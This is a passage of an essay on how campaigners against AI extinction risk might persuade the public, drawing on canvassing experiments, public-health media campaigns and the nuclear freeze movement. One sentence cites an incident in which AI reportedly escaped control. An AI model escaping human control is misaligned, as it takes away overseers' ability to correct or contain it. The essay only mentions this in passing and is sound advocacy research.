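The 501 voters in the study had already answered a survey that seemed unrelated to the visit. Canvassers talked to a randomly chosen half about transgender people and to the rest about recycling, so both groups had opened the door to a friendly stranger. The conversation about transgender people made voters about ten points warmer towards them on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference was still there three months later. Support for the law also rose, even after voters saw opposing arguments.

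Later tests on a larger scale found smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places. When canvassers discussed immigration using arguments alone, attitudes did not change. When they also exchanged stories with voters, attitudes shifted by 0.08 standard deviations, or about four percentage points on an evenly divided question, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, about transgender people, found shifts of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

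### Would deep canvassing work for a technical risk?

The method relies on a memory that resembles the subject. Nearly everyone can remember being judged unfairly, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. A canvasser could ask when the voter lost control of something they had started, or when a company changed their life without asking. These memories might make people care more about who controls AI. They wouldn't explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous, and a person who came to expect extinction because of a story about a layoff would be more worried but have no better reason to be.

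Canvassers warning about AI also want a different kind of change. The experiments measured how people felt about a group and whether they would protect it, and feeling more generous towards the group can be enough to change their answers. Extinction risk is a claim about what a technology will do, and someone can feel warmly towards the canvasser but still think the claim is false.

One of the differences may help AI campaigners, because few people have a view of superintelligence to defend. On prejudice, people can feel accused when a stranger raises the subject, so a non-judgmental exchange lowers their defences. Arguments failed on immigration, which voters had been hearing about for years, but the Harvard newcomers shifted their views after an hour of mostly argument. A doorstep conversation about AI might therefore need less storytelling and more time for questions.

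Stories may be more useful for getting people to act. The cyclist's interviewees reacted strongly to the idea of not being needed, and a retired machinist or a parent could say a lot about that in ten minutes. As with messages about jobs, though, such a conversation could lead a person to support help for displaced workers and nothing more. Researchers could test this by comparing visits that use stories about work with visits that explain superintelligence, then asking both groups about a ban four months later.

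### What in-person work costs

The audience sizes in the table come from the events described above, and the other inputs are assumptions. Each hour of work is counted at $30, whether paid or volunteered. A workshop takes 10 hours in total, including publicity and travel, and a book talk takes 40, with rooms free for both. A canvasser has three full conversations every two hours, allowing for training and unanswered doors.

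| Format | People | Staff hours per person | Cost per person | Cost per minute of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour workshop, poor turnout | 4 | 2.5 | $75 | $1.25 |
| One-hour workshop, average turnout | 20 | 0.5 | $15 | 25 cents |
| One-hour workshop, good turnout | 67 | 0.15 | $4.50 | 7 cents |
| One-hour book talk | 180 | 0.22 | $6.70 | 11 cents |
| Ten-minute deep canvass | 1 | 0.67 | $20 | $2 |

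A minute at an average workshop costs twice as much as a minute of a short YouTube advertisement, and more than 100 times as much as a minute of *AI 2027*. The higher cost is justified only if workshop participants change more, stay changed for longer or do more afterwards.

Canvassing could be a much cheaper way than advertising to change opinion lastingly. If it shifted opinion on AI by four points, as it did on immigration, each change would cost $20 ÷ 0.04, or $500. In the North Carolina example, advertising with a one-point effect initially cost $28 per person persuaded. But if that effect halved every two weeks, only one in 256 of those people would still hold the new view after 16 weeks, and each would have cost about $7,000. This comparison assumes that deep canvassing works on AI at all and that advertising's effect fades at that rate, and neither assumption has been tested.

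Neither workshops nor canvassing can reach a whole state. At $15 a person, the $1.2 million that the Future of Life Institute spent on advertising in North Carolina would pay for 80,000 people to attend workshops, less than 1% of the state's adults. Those workshops would number 4,000 and take 40,000 staff hours, about a year's work for 20 full-time employees. A campaign with a few organisers would do better to choose a handful of legislative districts and work in them repeatedly.

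### Who comes, and who could bring them

A poster in a library attracts people who already care. Suppose that 27% of a town's adults think AI is likely to cause extinction, the share of voters in Jain's poll, and that they are four times as likely as the other adults to come to a workshop. They would fill 12 of the 20 chairs. The organiser would have eight people left to persuade, and could easily mistake the room's opinion for the town's.

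A local host can give campaigners an audience that came for another reason. If a union gives 20 minutes of its monthly meeting to AI and 40 members are there for the pay negotiations, about 11 would already agree with the campaigners and 29 would not, assuming the members resemble the town. A congregation that stays for coffee after a service offers the same advantage, and its members meet again the next week, when someone can answer the questions they thought of at home. Campaigners against nuclear weapons used town meetings in a similar way in the 1980s.

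The AI Safety Awareness Project has had this idea from early on. In a 2025 appeal for volunteers, the AI Safety Awareness Foundation sought unions, churches and libraries as partners, and argued that local people make the best facilitators even if they know nothing about AI. FAR.Labs' *Who Gets a Say in AI?*, an invitation to a session with the project's team in Berkeley, adds police forces to the list. It says that AI safety has a "reach problem", because people in the field talk mostly to each other.

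The AI Safety Awareness Project has gone furthest in libraries. Rhode Island's Office of Library and Information Services arranged a day of training with the project so that library staff could lead discussion groups. The project's *Libraries at the Forefront of AI* set a goal for October 2026 of "hundreds of library staff leading hundreds of conversations". WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026), a September webinar, offered librarians ready-made discussions.

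This would make in-person work take much less of the campaign's time. If two trainers spent a total of 40 hours preparing 30 librarians, and each librarian then led three discussions as part of their job, each with a different group of 15 people, the campaign would reach 1,350 people and spend less than two minutes of its own time on each.

In return, the campaign loses some control of the message, as sponsors do with online creators. The AI Safety Awareness Project's discussion kit lets librarians choose between topics such as child safety, data centres and "The AI Takeover", and a cautious branch manager may well choose child safety. The project trains librarians to expect questions such as why we can't just turn AI off, but a facilitator with no background in AI may still struggle to answer. Public libraries also try to be neutral, so some may leave out the slide that tells people to call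 their senators. A union or a church can urge its members to act, but it will probably have its own idea of what they should ask for.

Local hosts don't remove self-selection altogether. Library visitors differ from people who never use a library, and the project's daytime sessions for older people exclude most of those with jobs. In Britain, the Association for Science and Discovery Centres planned to collect postcodes at events in 15 science centres to check who its AI events reached, and to direct activity towards areas that such events usually miss (*Demystifying AI Evaluation Report*, 2026). AI campaigners could do the same by adding one question to a form.

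They could also test whether workshops work. During its week in Hawaii, the AI Safety Awareness Project ran a general session on where AI is going and another on data privacy. Organisers could invite people to register for "a workshop on AI", then randomly assign each person to attend one of the two first. A month later, before anyone attended the other session, a short survey would ask both groups about a range of risks. If half of the privacy group rated loss of control a serious danger, detecting a share 15 points higher in the other group would take about 180 people in each, or 18 workshops of average size. The privacy session would serve as the comparison, as recycling did in Miami, because both groups would have been curious enough to come and would have met the same friendly facilitators.

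## What do public-health campaigns show about advertising and face-to-face work?

Health campaigns have helped large numbers of people stop smoking, usually by shifting behaviour a few percentage points at a time. Successful campaigns repeated their message for months or years and asked for something a person could do alone. Researchers have compared advertising with face-to-face teaching in small towns, but nobody has done this for AI risk.

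### Three towns in California

In 1972 a team at Stanford University began testing whether it could lower the risk of heart disease in whole towns. Maccoby (1976) describes the design in *The Stanford Heart Disease Prevention Program*. Gilroy received a two-year mass-media campaign. Watsonville received the same campaign, plus classes and home counselling for some of the residents at highest risk. Tracy, relatively isolated from the other towns' media, received no campaign and served as the control. Each year the team interviewed and examined a random sample of adults aged 35 to 59 in all three towns.

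The media campaign was heavy for such small places. In the first year it included about 50 television spots, more than 100 radio spots, newspaper columns, billboards and mailed leaflets. The materials warned about heart disease and also taught skills, such as how to prepare healthier food. About a fifth of residents spoke Spanish, and the team designed a separate campaign for them, with its own radio soap opera, instead of translating the English one. The face-to-face course in Watsonville took 15 hours over eight lessons, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Prevention of Physical Illness*.

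The table shows changes after two years, relative to Tracy.

| | Cigarettes per day | Number of smokers | Cholesterol | Systolic blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilroy, media only | −4.8% | −5.8% | −3.8% | −8.6% |
| Watsonville, media only | −11.2% | −2.6% | −2.3% | −5.9% |
| Watsonville, media plus instruction | −25.1% | −31.6% | −3.6% | −5.8% |

Face-to-face instruction made a large difference to smoking and almost none to cholesterol or blood pressure. Farquhar, MacCoby and colleagues report in *Community education for cardiovascular health* (2016, a reprint of their 1977 paper) that Watsonville improved faster at first, but that overall risk had fallen by a similar amount in both towns by the end of the second year. The Institute of Medicine puts the reductions at about 25% in Gilroy and 30% in Watsonville. It appears that media alone could teach people to change what they ate,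 but that smokers needed help from a person.

Three towns are too few to draw firm conclusions from comparing them. People who received only the media campaign cut their cigarette use more than twice as much in Watsonville as in Gilroy. Their neighbours may have passed on what they learned in class, or the towns may have differed in other ways. The comparison within Watsonville is stronger evidence because the team chose at random which high-risk residents to invite to the classes.

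The people in the surveys were also unusual. Only about two-thirds of those eligible took part. The team mailed them leaflets and sent them their medical results each year, so they probably paid more attention to the campaign than other residents did.

Maccoby thought that residents of stable towns of 10,000 to 12,000 people, where most were not commuters, might spread the messages by word of mouth more than people in large cities would. The study didn't include a city, so this remained a guess.

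### What happened when researchers used more towns

Stanford's next study ran for five years in two medium-sized cities, with three others for comparison. The average adult came across 527 messages, or about 26 hours of material. The campaign cost about $4 per adult per year, nearly 30 times the 14 cents per adult that the Future of Life Institute spent in North Carolina, before adjusting for inflation since the 1980s. The Institute of Medicine reports a 16% fall in heart disease risk in the cities that received the campaign. But health also improved unexpectedly fast in the comparison cities, so it was hard to tell how much the campaign had contributed.

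Similar programmes elsewhere did worse. *Community education for cardiovascular disease prevention* (Luepker, Murray and colleagues, 1994) describes five to six years of media, community organising and teaching in three Minnesota communities, each matched with a comparison community. In one analysis, smoking fell modestly among women but not men; in another, it didn't fall in either group. A programme in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, had no significant effect.

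In the Community Intervention Trial for Smoking Cessation (COMMIT), researchers paired 22 communities, with ten pairs in the United States and one in Canada, and randomly picked one community in each pair for four years of local anti-smoking work. The budget was $45 million. Volunteers in each chosen community formed boards and task forces and ran the activities themselves, within a common plan.

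*Community intervention trial for smoking cessation (COMMIT)* (Glynn, Shopland and colleagues, 1995) followed more than 20,000 smokers. Among heavy smokers, the main target, 18.0% quit in the campaign towns and 18.7% in the comparison towns, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among lighter smokers, the figures were 30.6% and 27.5%, so the campaign produced about one extra quitter for every 32 of them.

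Nearly a third of lighter smokers quit during the campaign, but more than a quarter would have quit anyway. Without the comparison towns, the organisers could have claimed credit for everyone who quit.

*Smoking Control and the COMMIT Experience* (Shopland, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that every COMMIT community built a working structure and met the plan's objectives. An AI group could likewise have an active committee in every county seat and still change very few minds.

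The small gain was greatest among smokers with a high school education or less, whom other methods had hardly helped. This is some reason to expect local work to achieve more in places that campaigns usually neglect. The volunteers were also competing with cigarette companies, whose national spending on advertising and promotion rose during the trial from about $3.3 billion in 1988 to $5.2 billion in 1992.

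### Advertising that reduced smoking

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched *Tips From Former Smokers* in 2012. Its advertisements show real people living with the damage smoking did to them and tell viewers where to get help.

The CDC measures exposure to its Tips From Former Smokers campaign in gross rating points, the percentage of an audience an advertisement reaches multiplied by the number of times each person sees it. Between 2012 and 2018 the campaign averaged 1,200 points per quarter on air, or about 12 viewings per person in the audience. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, compared smokers in places and periods with more and less advertising. They estimate that this much advertising raised the share who tried to quit in a quarter by 3.9 percentage points, from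 about a third without the advertisements.

Shrestha, Davis and colleagues, in *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*, put the campaign's cost over those seven years at $490 million. The last column is that cost divided by their estimate of each result.

| Result | Estimated number | Campaign cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to quit | 16.4 million | $30 |
| Quit that lasted six months | 1.19 million | $413 |
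| Quit that lasted for life | 642,200 | $763 |

Only about one attempt in 25 led to a permanent quit, so the campaign's cost per attempt was about a twenty-fifth of its cost per permanent quit. The advertisements directed people to help that already existed, and the campaign's costs exclude the $3.2 billion that the health system spent on counselling and medication for people who tried to quit.

These are estimates from a statistical model, and most of the researchers worked for the agency that ran the campaign. A randomised trial in 2013 supports the estimates. McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the dose of television advertising in a national antismoking media campaign*, tested what extra advertising added to the national campaign. They left out the 20 largest media markets, where airtime was too expensive, and randomly chose 67 of the other 190 to receive three times the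 planned national dose of 800 points.

In the markets with more advertising, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. The gap was much wider among African-American smokers, at 50.9% compared with 31.8%. Non-smokers in those markets were also more likely to talk to family or friends about the dangers of smoking (43%, compared with 36% elsewhere).

This study is similar to the media-market trial proposed earlier for AI advertising, and it shows that such a trial is practical. It excluded 20 markets, including the San Francisco Bay Area, so it measured the effect on people elsewhere. However, participants reported their own attempts to quit.

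The "truth" campaign set out to stop teenagers from starting to smoke, mainly by exposing how cigarette companies had deceived the public. The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* summarises one cohort study, which found that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting between 2000 and 2004.

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compares the "truth" campaign with "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign by the cigarette company Philip Morris. Exposure to "truth" strengthened anti-smoking beliefs in teenagers at both high and low risk of smoking, while exposure to the Philip Morris campaign strengthened them only in the low-risk group. The study followed the same teenagers over time, which makes it less likely that differences in who remembers which advertisements explain part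 of this pattern.

It is less certain whether the effect lasts. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* reports no link between the advertisements people had seen at 18 and whether they started smoking in the next year or two. Many people who were going to start had presumably done so by 18, which would make an effect hard to detect, but the effect may also have faded.

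Like the anti-smoking campaign "truth", MIRI's *Do not accept* accuses companies of breaking their promises. Anger at an industry can apparently persuade people who would ignore a lecture. However, "truth" asked teenagers to refuse a cigarette, which each of them could do alone.

### A billion dollars without a benefit

Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress gave nearly $1 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which tried to stop young people from using marijuana. Almost all young people saw the campaign. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues interviewed a national sample up to four times and found that the typical young person recalled seeing two or three anti-drug advertisements a week (*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*, 2008).

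Most of the analyses showed no effect, but in a few, seeing more of the advertisements was linked to worse outcomes. In one round of interviews, young people who had seen more of them later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and were less convinced that others disapproved of it. In another round, those who had seen more were somewhat more likely to start using it.

The evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The researchers ran many analyses, some of which would suggest harm by chance alone, and the effect on starting marijuana use was barely statistically significant. They still concluded that benefits were unlikely and delayed harm was possible.

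One explanation they considered is that so many warnings made drug use seem common. A teenager who sees an advertisement against marijuana in every programme break may conclude that everyone else is smoking it. Teenagers may also have resented being told what to do. AI campaigners could similarly make giving in to the technology companies seem normal by stressing that everyone has already done it. It would be safer, and accurate, to say that most Americans want stricter rules.

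The campaign's budget was more than 100 times that of "Protect What's Human". A smaller trial before the national launch, with some media markets left out, could have revealed the problem much more cheaply.

### What pandemic advertising achieved

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health organisations ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram as randomised experiments. The platform withheld each advertisement from a random group of users, then asked people in both groups a short survey question. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 of these experiments by 174 organisations, which spent about $40 million and reached 2.1 billion people.

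On average, the advertisements changed people's stated beliefs about vaccines by close to 1%, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced. They were especially effective at teaching people how to get a vaccine. The researchers also estimated that each additional vaccination cost $5.68, but this figure is less reliable because they inferred it from the usual relationship between survey answers and vaccination rates rather than recording who got vaccinated.

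In the North Carolina example, a one-point effect cost $28 per person persuaded. The vaccine campaigns were cheaper mainly because they spent about 2 cents per person reached. They ran in 15 languages, and advertising is much cheaper in many countries than in the United States. AI campaigners can use the same method, though they may pay more.

Another pandemic trial measured what people did. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, tested short Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. They randomly assigned about 800 American counties to heavy or light advertising, and randomly chose which postcodes in each county would see the videos. About 12 million users saw them at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

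In the days before each holiday, people in the counties with heavy advertising cut the distance they travelled by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties. Infections over the following weeks were 3.5% lower in the postcodes that received the videos. Neither measure relied on survey answers.

Eight hundred counties is about a quarter of the country's total, so advertising can clearly be tested well beyond a few big cities. But the main results of both pandemic studies are averages, and a campaign could work well on average while having little effect in remote places. Smoking research provides more evidence about neglected groups, specifically less-educated smokers in COMMIT and African-American smokers in the *Tips* trial.

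The doctors and nurses also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. Every town has nurses, and most people already trust them to know about infection. There may be nobody in town whose job gives them similar authority on superintelligence, and the people who do have that authority disagree in public.

### When does fear work?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them. In Kim Witte's theory, published in 1992, people respond to a fear appeal in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they ask whether they can do anything about it.

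That second judgement covers both whether the recommended action would reduce the danger and whether the person can take it. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer, and that she can quit, acts to reduce the danger. If she feels trapped, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by changing the channel or deciding that the doctors exaggerate. On this theory, frightening people who see no way out makes things worse.

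Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to fear*, combined experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. On a question that divides people evenly, that is a shift of more than ten percentage points. Advertising in ordinary life achieves much less, but the participants in these experiments had usually agreed to look at the message.

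Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could act and that acting would help, but on average even those that offered no solution were better than nothing. Messages also worked better when the danger was severe and personal, and when they asked for one act instead of a continuing habit. The researchers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired, so the evidence didn't support the most pessimistic part of Witte's theory.

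Extinction warnings describe a very severe threat to practically everyone, and they tend to ask for a single act, such as a signature. Their weakness is that, although almost anyone can send an email, few people will expect it to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

A campaign can tell people what earlier emails achieved, though it can't honestly promise that another will work. The successful message in the protest-rights trial similarly described protests that had worked.

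Most fear-appeal experiments concern dangers that people can reduce themselves, such as disease and accidents. No one knows whether the same average effect would hold for a threat that only governments and companies can remove.

Anti-smoking campaigns show how to pair fear with an action. In *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines*, Davis, Alexander and colleagues (2015) studied *Tips* advertisements that showed a person breathing through a hole in the throat, then gave a telephone number viewers could call immediately for free help. An extra 100 rating points a week was associated with 89 more calls a week in a typical area code.

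### Conditions for success

Wakefield, Loken and Hornik reviewed campaigns on subjects from road safety to cancer screening in *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (2010). They concluded that mass media can improve behaviour across large populations, or stop it from getting worse. Campaigns were more likely to succeed when enough people saw the messages over a long enough period, when the necessary services were available, and when laws and local programmes encouraged the same behaviour. One-off acts such as a vaccination or a screening test were easier to influence than habits.

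How long a campaign runs seems to matter as much as how much it spends. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* reports that smoking fell while the state increased its advertising from 2003, and that the improvement levelled off when the state cut back in 2008 and 2009. In *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) found that youth smoking kept falling at first after Florida ended its own "truth" campaign for teenagers, but had risen among those aged 16 and over by 2006. Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

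The same thing may now be happening nationally. Tobacco Reporter's *American Lung Association Releases Tobacco Control Report* (2026) says that the federal government planned to end *Tips* in 2026 and had effectively dismantled the CDC office behind it. In July, the New York Times' *Efforts to Help Smokers Quit Stall Under Trump* (2026) reported that calls to quitlines had plummeted after the campaign went off the air. After decades of warnings, Americans generally know that smoking is dangerous, and the advertisements seem to have prompted people to act on that belief.

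Smokers needed reminding for a long time, so knowing the risk was not enough. This bears on the argument over whether the problem for AI campaigns is low public awareness or low salience. A single month of advertising about AI, however well made, is far less than the anti-smoking campaigns needed.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The success of campaigns that persuade people to protect themselves is weak evidence that similar advertising would produce letters and votes about AI risk. A smoker who quits begins to lower her own risk even if nobody else quits. People can reduce their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe only by helping to change what companies and governments do, and they get the same protection if others do that work. The holiday videos are a closer comparison because staying at home also protects other people, but everyone who stayed at home lowered their own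 risk too.

Public health also relies on collective measures. COMMIT didn't try to change town-wide laws, and Shopland and colleagues wrote afterwards that policies such as cigarette taxes and smoke-free buildings mattered at least as much as services for individual smokers. AI campaigns start with policy change, which is harder, without having spent years helping people to act for themselves.

Health campaigns also ask for changes whose results people can see more easily. People who quit smoking save money and cough less, and the Stanford team told participants each year how their blood pressure and cholesterol had changed. Someone who writes to a senator about superintelligence may get a form letter, and if no catastrophe follows, she can't tell whether she helped to prevent it. Campaigners could give supporters some feedback by telling them how their representative replied, how many neighbours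 also wrote, and whether a bill moved forward. This would show them political progress, but not whether the risk had fallen.

The evidence also differs. By the time *Tips* began, researchers had studied smokers' deaths for more than half a century, and the campaign could film people living with the harm. AI campaigns have no victims of extinction to film, and experts disagree about whether it will happen. Health campaigns have sometimes started before the science was complete. When the Stanford study began, researchers had linked diet to heart disease, and although no experiment had established how large the risk was, they could count heart attacks. AI campaigners have to argue from surveys of experts, reasoning about future systems, and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which show that AI can escape control but not that it could kill everyone.

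In some ways AI campaigners have the easier job. Nicotine is addictive, and most people who try to quit go back to smoking, whereas signing something takes a minute and no effort afterward. But a third of the people *Tips* addressed would have tried to quit in any quarter without it, which helps explain why an attempt cost only $30. Very few people were already about to write to a lawmaker about superintelligence, so the cost of a letter could be closer to the $2,000 in the imaginary campaign at the start, even though writing one is much easier than quitting.

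The way messages travel in towns carries over best to AI campaigns. Advertising made non-smokers talk to their families, and Maccoby suspected that such talk spreads further in a small, settled place. Neither effect depends on the topic being health. An AI campaign could test the idea by advertising in a dozen small towns, adding library discussions in half of them, and then surveying residents who attended nothing. If those residents had heard about the discussions from a neighbour, a discussion for 20 people would be reaching more of the town than the 20 who came.

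## What do campaigns about nuclear weapons, climate change and other large risks show?

Nobody can escape nuclear war or climate change by changing their own habits, so campaigns about them resemble AI campaigns more closely than anti-smoking campaigns do. The most encouraging example is the American nuclear freeze movement, which won votes in small towns and then statewide, although Congress never enacted a freeze. Films about nuclear war and global warming drew attention, but their measured effects were small or brief.

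### Six months in Cincinnati

From September 1947 to March 1948, supporters of the United Nations tried to teach everyone in Cincinnati, Ohio, about the new organisation. They distributed almost 60,000 pieces of literature and contacted 2,800 clubs. One radio station broadcast facts about the UN up to 150 times a week.

The National Opinion Research Center surveyed residents before and after the campaign, and Shirley Star and Helen Hughes reported the results in *Report of an Educational Campaign* (1950). About three in ten adults couldn't give the UN's main purpose beforehand, and nearly as many couldn't afterwards. The slogan was "Peace begins with the United Nations, and the United Nations begins with you". One woman said she had heard it over and over but had never found out what it meant.

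The first survey had found that interest mattered more than knowledge. People who were curious but poorly informed welcomed information about the UN, while well-informed people who weren't interested paid little attention. The researchers therefore advised the organisers to focus on interesting the groups that knew least, but the campaign's material reached few of them. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) reports that the material mostly reached men, younger people and the better educated, and that older and less educated residents virtually ignored it.

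Cincinnati had no comparison city, and worsening relations with the Soviet Union may have hidden some gain in goodwill towards the UN. American officials included a comparison city when they advertised the UN's human rights declaration in newspapers in Salonica, Greece, in 1952. *Measuring the Effectiveness of an Overseas Information Campaign* reports that people who already held favourable views were the most likely to read the advertisements.

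In *Some Reasons Why Information Campaigns Fail* (1947), Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley argued that some people are very hard to reach with any information about public affairs, and that the rest prefer information that fits what they already think. They also argued that two people can interpret the same fact differently, and that learning it may not change either one's attitude. The number of leaflets a campaign hands out doesn't show whether people read them, how they interpreted them, or whether their attitudes changed.

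Star and Hughes concluded that people take in information only when they see that it affects their own lives. Campaigns about AI have an advantage, since many people already use AI or worry about it at work. But "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could fail in the same way as the Cincinnati slogan.

### Does more publicity help the people who know least?

Tichenor and colleagues suspected that heavy news coverage widens differences in knowledge. Under their "knowledge gap" hypothesis, everyone may learn something, but better-educated people learn faster because they read more easily, already know more about the subject and have more acquaintances who discuss it.

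One of the examples, like AI risk, was a prediction about technology. Pollsters asked Americans several times between 1949 and 1965 whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. Among the college-educated, the share who said yes rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among those who had only been to grade school, it was still only 38% four years before the moon landing, after the launch of satellites and the first crewed flights.

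These polls don't isolate the effect of news coverage, because schools and the population also changed over the 16 years and the time limit in the question varied. Still, a national campaign that raises average awareness of superintelligence could leave rural residents without degrees further behind. Measuring awareness separately by education would show whether this happened.

Tichenor and colleagues thought the gap might close if publicity continued after the most active people had learned the message. They noted that advertising is repeated constantly, which helps other people learn, while news about science is not. The Cincinnati slogan failed despite being repeated, so a campaign needs to repeat an explanation that people can follow.

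A shocking event can make the public aware of a danger in a way that publicity can't. A 1946 survey found that 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb in the summer before the Cincinnati campaign began to take shape, according to Eberhart (2020), a reissued article. Anti-nuclear campaigners didn't have to convince people that the weapon existed or that it could destroy a city, while AI campaigners still have to explain how the danger would arise.

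### How the freeze spread through small towns

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, organisers put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day.

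Vermont's nuclear freeze campaign used town meetings, where residents gather each March to vote on local business. In 1982 the freeze passed in 160 of the 192 towns that had it on the agenda, according to The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power*. The Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Vermont* gives a similar total of over 160 towns, but also counts votes from 1981.

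Few people voted in some of these towns. The Burlington Free Press (1982) reported that Pittsfield backed the freeze by 43 to 2 and Franklin rejected it by 113 to 11. Vermont then had about 0.2% of the American population, the same share as San Francisco has today, yet its vote attracted attention around the world. News of 160 town votes showed that ordinary people, many of them in conservative places, had discussed a proposal and agreed to it, which a paid billboard can't show.

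People also raised the main objection at the meetings. Mt. Ear Chronicles describes one where Joe Sullivan won applause by asking how many towns in Russia would be voting on the question. Bill Marvel also won applause when he replied that this was all the more reason to act. AI campaigners face the same objection about China, and a neighbour may answer it more convincingly than a visitor from Berkeley.

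Doctors gave the movement against nuclear weapons authority. Physicians for Social Responsibility, founded in the 1960s and revived in the late 1970s, held talks in which doctors described what a nuclear bomb would do to the city where they were speaking. They said how many people would have burns and why local hospitals couldn't treat them. The talks made a distant threat local, and the doctors knew about burns from their own work. No one appears to have tested how much the talks changed opinion.

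AI campaigners have no profession with the authority that doctors had in warning about nuclear war, and their warnings can't be as specific. A doctor could describe the injuries from a one-megaton explosion over Des Moines, but nobody can describe in such detail how a superintelligence would kill people there.

### Seventeen million votes

The freeze reached state ballots in the autumn of 1982. A White House file, the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*, includes an article by the political scientist Austin Ranney with the results from nine states and the District of Columbia. Nearly 17 million people voted, about 58% of them in favor, and the freeze lost only in Arizona.

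Ranney's figures also show how much people cared about the freeze. For each state, the table compares the number of votes cast on the freeze with the number cast on the other measure in his list that drew the most votes.

| State | Support for the freeze | Votes on the freeze | Votes on the other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 74% | 1,791,000 | 1,934,000 (bottle deposits) |
| Oregon | 62% | 985,000 | 1,016,000 (self-service petrol) |
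| North Dakota | 58% | 238,000 | 261,000 (blackjack) |
| Michigan | 57% | 2,802,000 | 2,802,000 (utility rates) |
| California | 52% | 7,235,000 | 7,468,000 (handguns) |
| Arizona | 41% | 671,000 | 702,000 (bottle deposits) |

Ranney concluded that proposals to freeze the nuclear arms race didn't arouse the unusual interest some observers had predicted. Turnout averaged 37.6% of voting-age adults on the freeze measures and 40.2% on all 64 measures he studied. Oregon's results support his conclusion, since about 31,000 more people voted there on whether drivers could fill their own tanks than on the freeze. Some may have found the freeze harder to judge, so skipping it doesn't prove indifference.

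The nuclear freeze movement succeeded without making nuclear weapons everyone's main concern, because people who had come to vote on other things found the question on their ballots. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982*, voters in one group of towns north of Boston were asked whether their state representative should vote for a resolution urging the president to propose a freeze. The question specified who should act and what they should do. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts also records a version from another district that required "verification safeguards satisfactory to both countries", which addressed the worry that the Soviets would cheat.

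A ban on superintelligence is harder to put in one sentence than a nuclear freeze was. Satellites could count missile silos, and two governments controlled nearly all the weapons. A superintelligence ban has to define a system that doesn't exist yet and cover companies in several countries, whose training runs are harder to see from space. The freeze campaign's wording is still worth copying, since a local vote can name an official and a next step without settling every clause of a treaty.

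Some supporters linked the freeze to local concerns, as the Future of Life Institute does with AI. In May 1983 the Ohio Senate passed a freeze resolution by 19 votes to 14. A version of it in the White House file says that Ohio's cities desperately needed jobs, and that military spending created fewer of them than civilian spending. Republican senator Bill Ress offered an alternative that called for a "reduction" in new weapons production instead of a freeze and would have returned the savings to taxpayers. It lost by one vote. AI companies or their allies could likewise weaken a popular ban by proposing a milder measure with a similar title.

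### What the freeze changed in policy

The US House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but it wasn't binding, and the Senate rejected its own version that autumn. American missiles began arriving in West Germany in November, despite huge protests. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. An election combines every issue, and the economy mattered more to most people, so the result doesn't mean that voters had turned against the freeze.

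Officials can also be less impressed by a vote than the people who organised it. Wayne Valis, a White House aide, sent Ranney's article to his colleague Morton Blackwell and pointed out in a note that conservatives had won three-fifths of the year's referendums. Valis didn't mention that the freeze had been the liberals' greatest success.

The movement may still have influenced Reagan. His language about nuclear war became more conciliatory, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, because Gorbachev's arrival made new agreements possible and Reagan himself had long disliked nuclear weapons. For the missiles it covered, the treaty went further than a freeze, so the movement may have contributed to a better result than the one it proposed.

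Momentum was hard to maintain in the towns. The Burlington Free Press reported that 18 Vermont towns and cities considered similar questions a year after the big vote. Nine voted yes, six voted no, two renewed their earlier support and one postponed its decision. Many of the keenest towns had already voted, so the lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that opinion had changed. Opponents had also begun to organise. In one county the American Legion, a veterans' group, opposed separate "jobs for peace" measures in the larger towns.

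### A film that 100 million people watched

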